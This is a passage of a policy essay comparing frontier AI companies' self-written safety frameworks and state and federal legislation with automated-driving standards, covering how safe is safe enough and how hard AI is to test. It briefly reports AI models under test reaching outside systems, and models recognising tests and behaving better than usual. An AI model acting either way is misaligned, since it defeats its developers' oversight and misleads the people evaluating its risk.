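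Company-written frameworks may displace stricter regulation, and this is a more serious possibility for AI than it was for cars. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic had asked lawmakers to rely more on companies' own safety plans and less on enforcement before any harm occurred, and the final amendments partly did so. The governor vetoed the bill, and a year later California enacted SB 53, a milder law built around published frameworks. These events suggest displacement but don't prove it, because the governor objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models, not that company frameworks made it unnecessary.

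In 2026 Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. The company's text would have directly replaced outside rules, but only if Congress passed it. Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for binding rules that would burden his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

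### Compared with the driving documents

| | Driving | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | Mostly the company; regulators set a few, such as when a car must avoid a cut-in | The company |
| Do rivals share one text? | Yes, SaFAD and later IEEE 2846 | Only the two-page accord; each company has its own framework |
| Does a standards body rewrite it? | Yes, ISO and IEEE | Not so far |
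| Can an outsider test conformance? | Partly, with a roadside camera and the company's parameter values | Only with access that the company grants |
| May the company change it alone? | Its own paper, but not an ISO or IEEE text | Yes |

Competition creates the same problem for AI companies and car makers. Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to stop even if its competitors continue would apply equally to a car maker that was alone in choosing cautious RSS settings.

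Having to agree on a shared text can make it less specific, though. IEEE 2846 lost its formal model once rivals had to agree on it, and the White House accord is short and general. A single company can be more specific because nobody else has to accept its definitions, and it can revise them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while ISO needed 52 months for ISO/TS 5083. An AI safety standard that took that long would be badly out of date, but outsiders get little protection from a threshold that a company can redefine as its model approaches it.

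Outside checks on AI companies have developed further in one respect, because an outsider could examine four competitors in one study, which the IIHS could not do for driverless cars. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

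The comparison between cars and AI models doesn't help decide how safe is safe enough. UN regulators can require an automated car to match a competent and careful human driver. No human does the job of a model that answers millions of people at once, so nobody can say how much catastrophic harm a careful person would cause in its place. For one weapons threshold, Anthropic compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best models of 2023. This baseline measures how much the model helps the team, but it doesn't determine how much risk the public should accept.

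Frontier AI also has no equivalent of crash counts. If frontier models went three years without causing a catastrophe, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one catastrophe a year, and even one a year would be horrifying. Developers can't wait for better statistics, because a single catastrophe could be irreversible.

Smaller incidents might be used in place of catastrophes to estimate risk, as injuries are used in place of deaths on the road. Infosecurity Magazine lists several cases in which models under test reached outside systems, and the new state laws will produce more reports. Road safety researchers know roughly how many injury crashes occur for each fatal one, but nobody knows how many minor break-ins by AI models correspond to a catastrophe.

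General-purpose AI models are also harder to test than automated cars. A car has an operational design domain, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and some deliberately try to defeat its safeguards. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report. This problem is rare in cars, although Volkswagen once programmed its diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.
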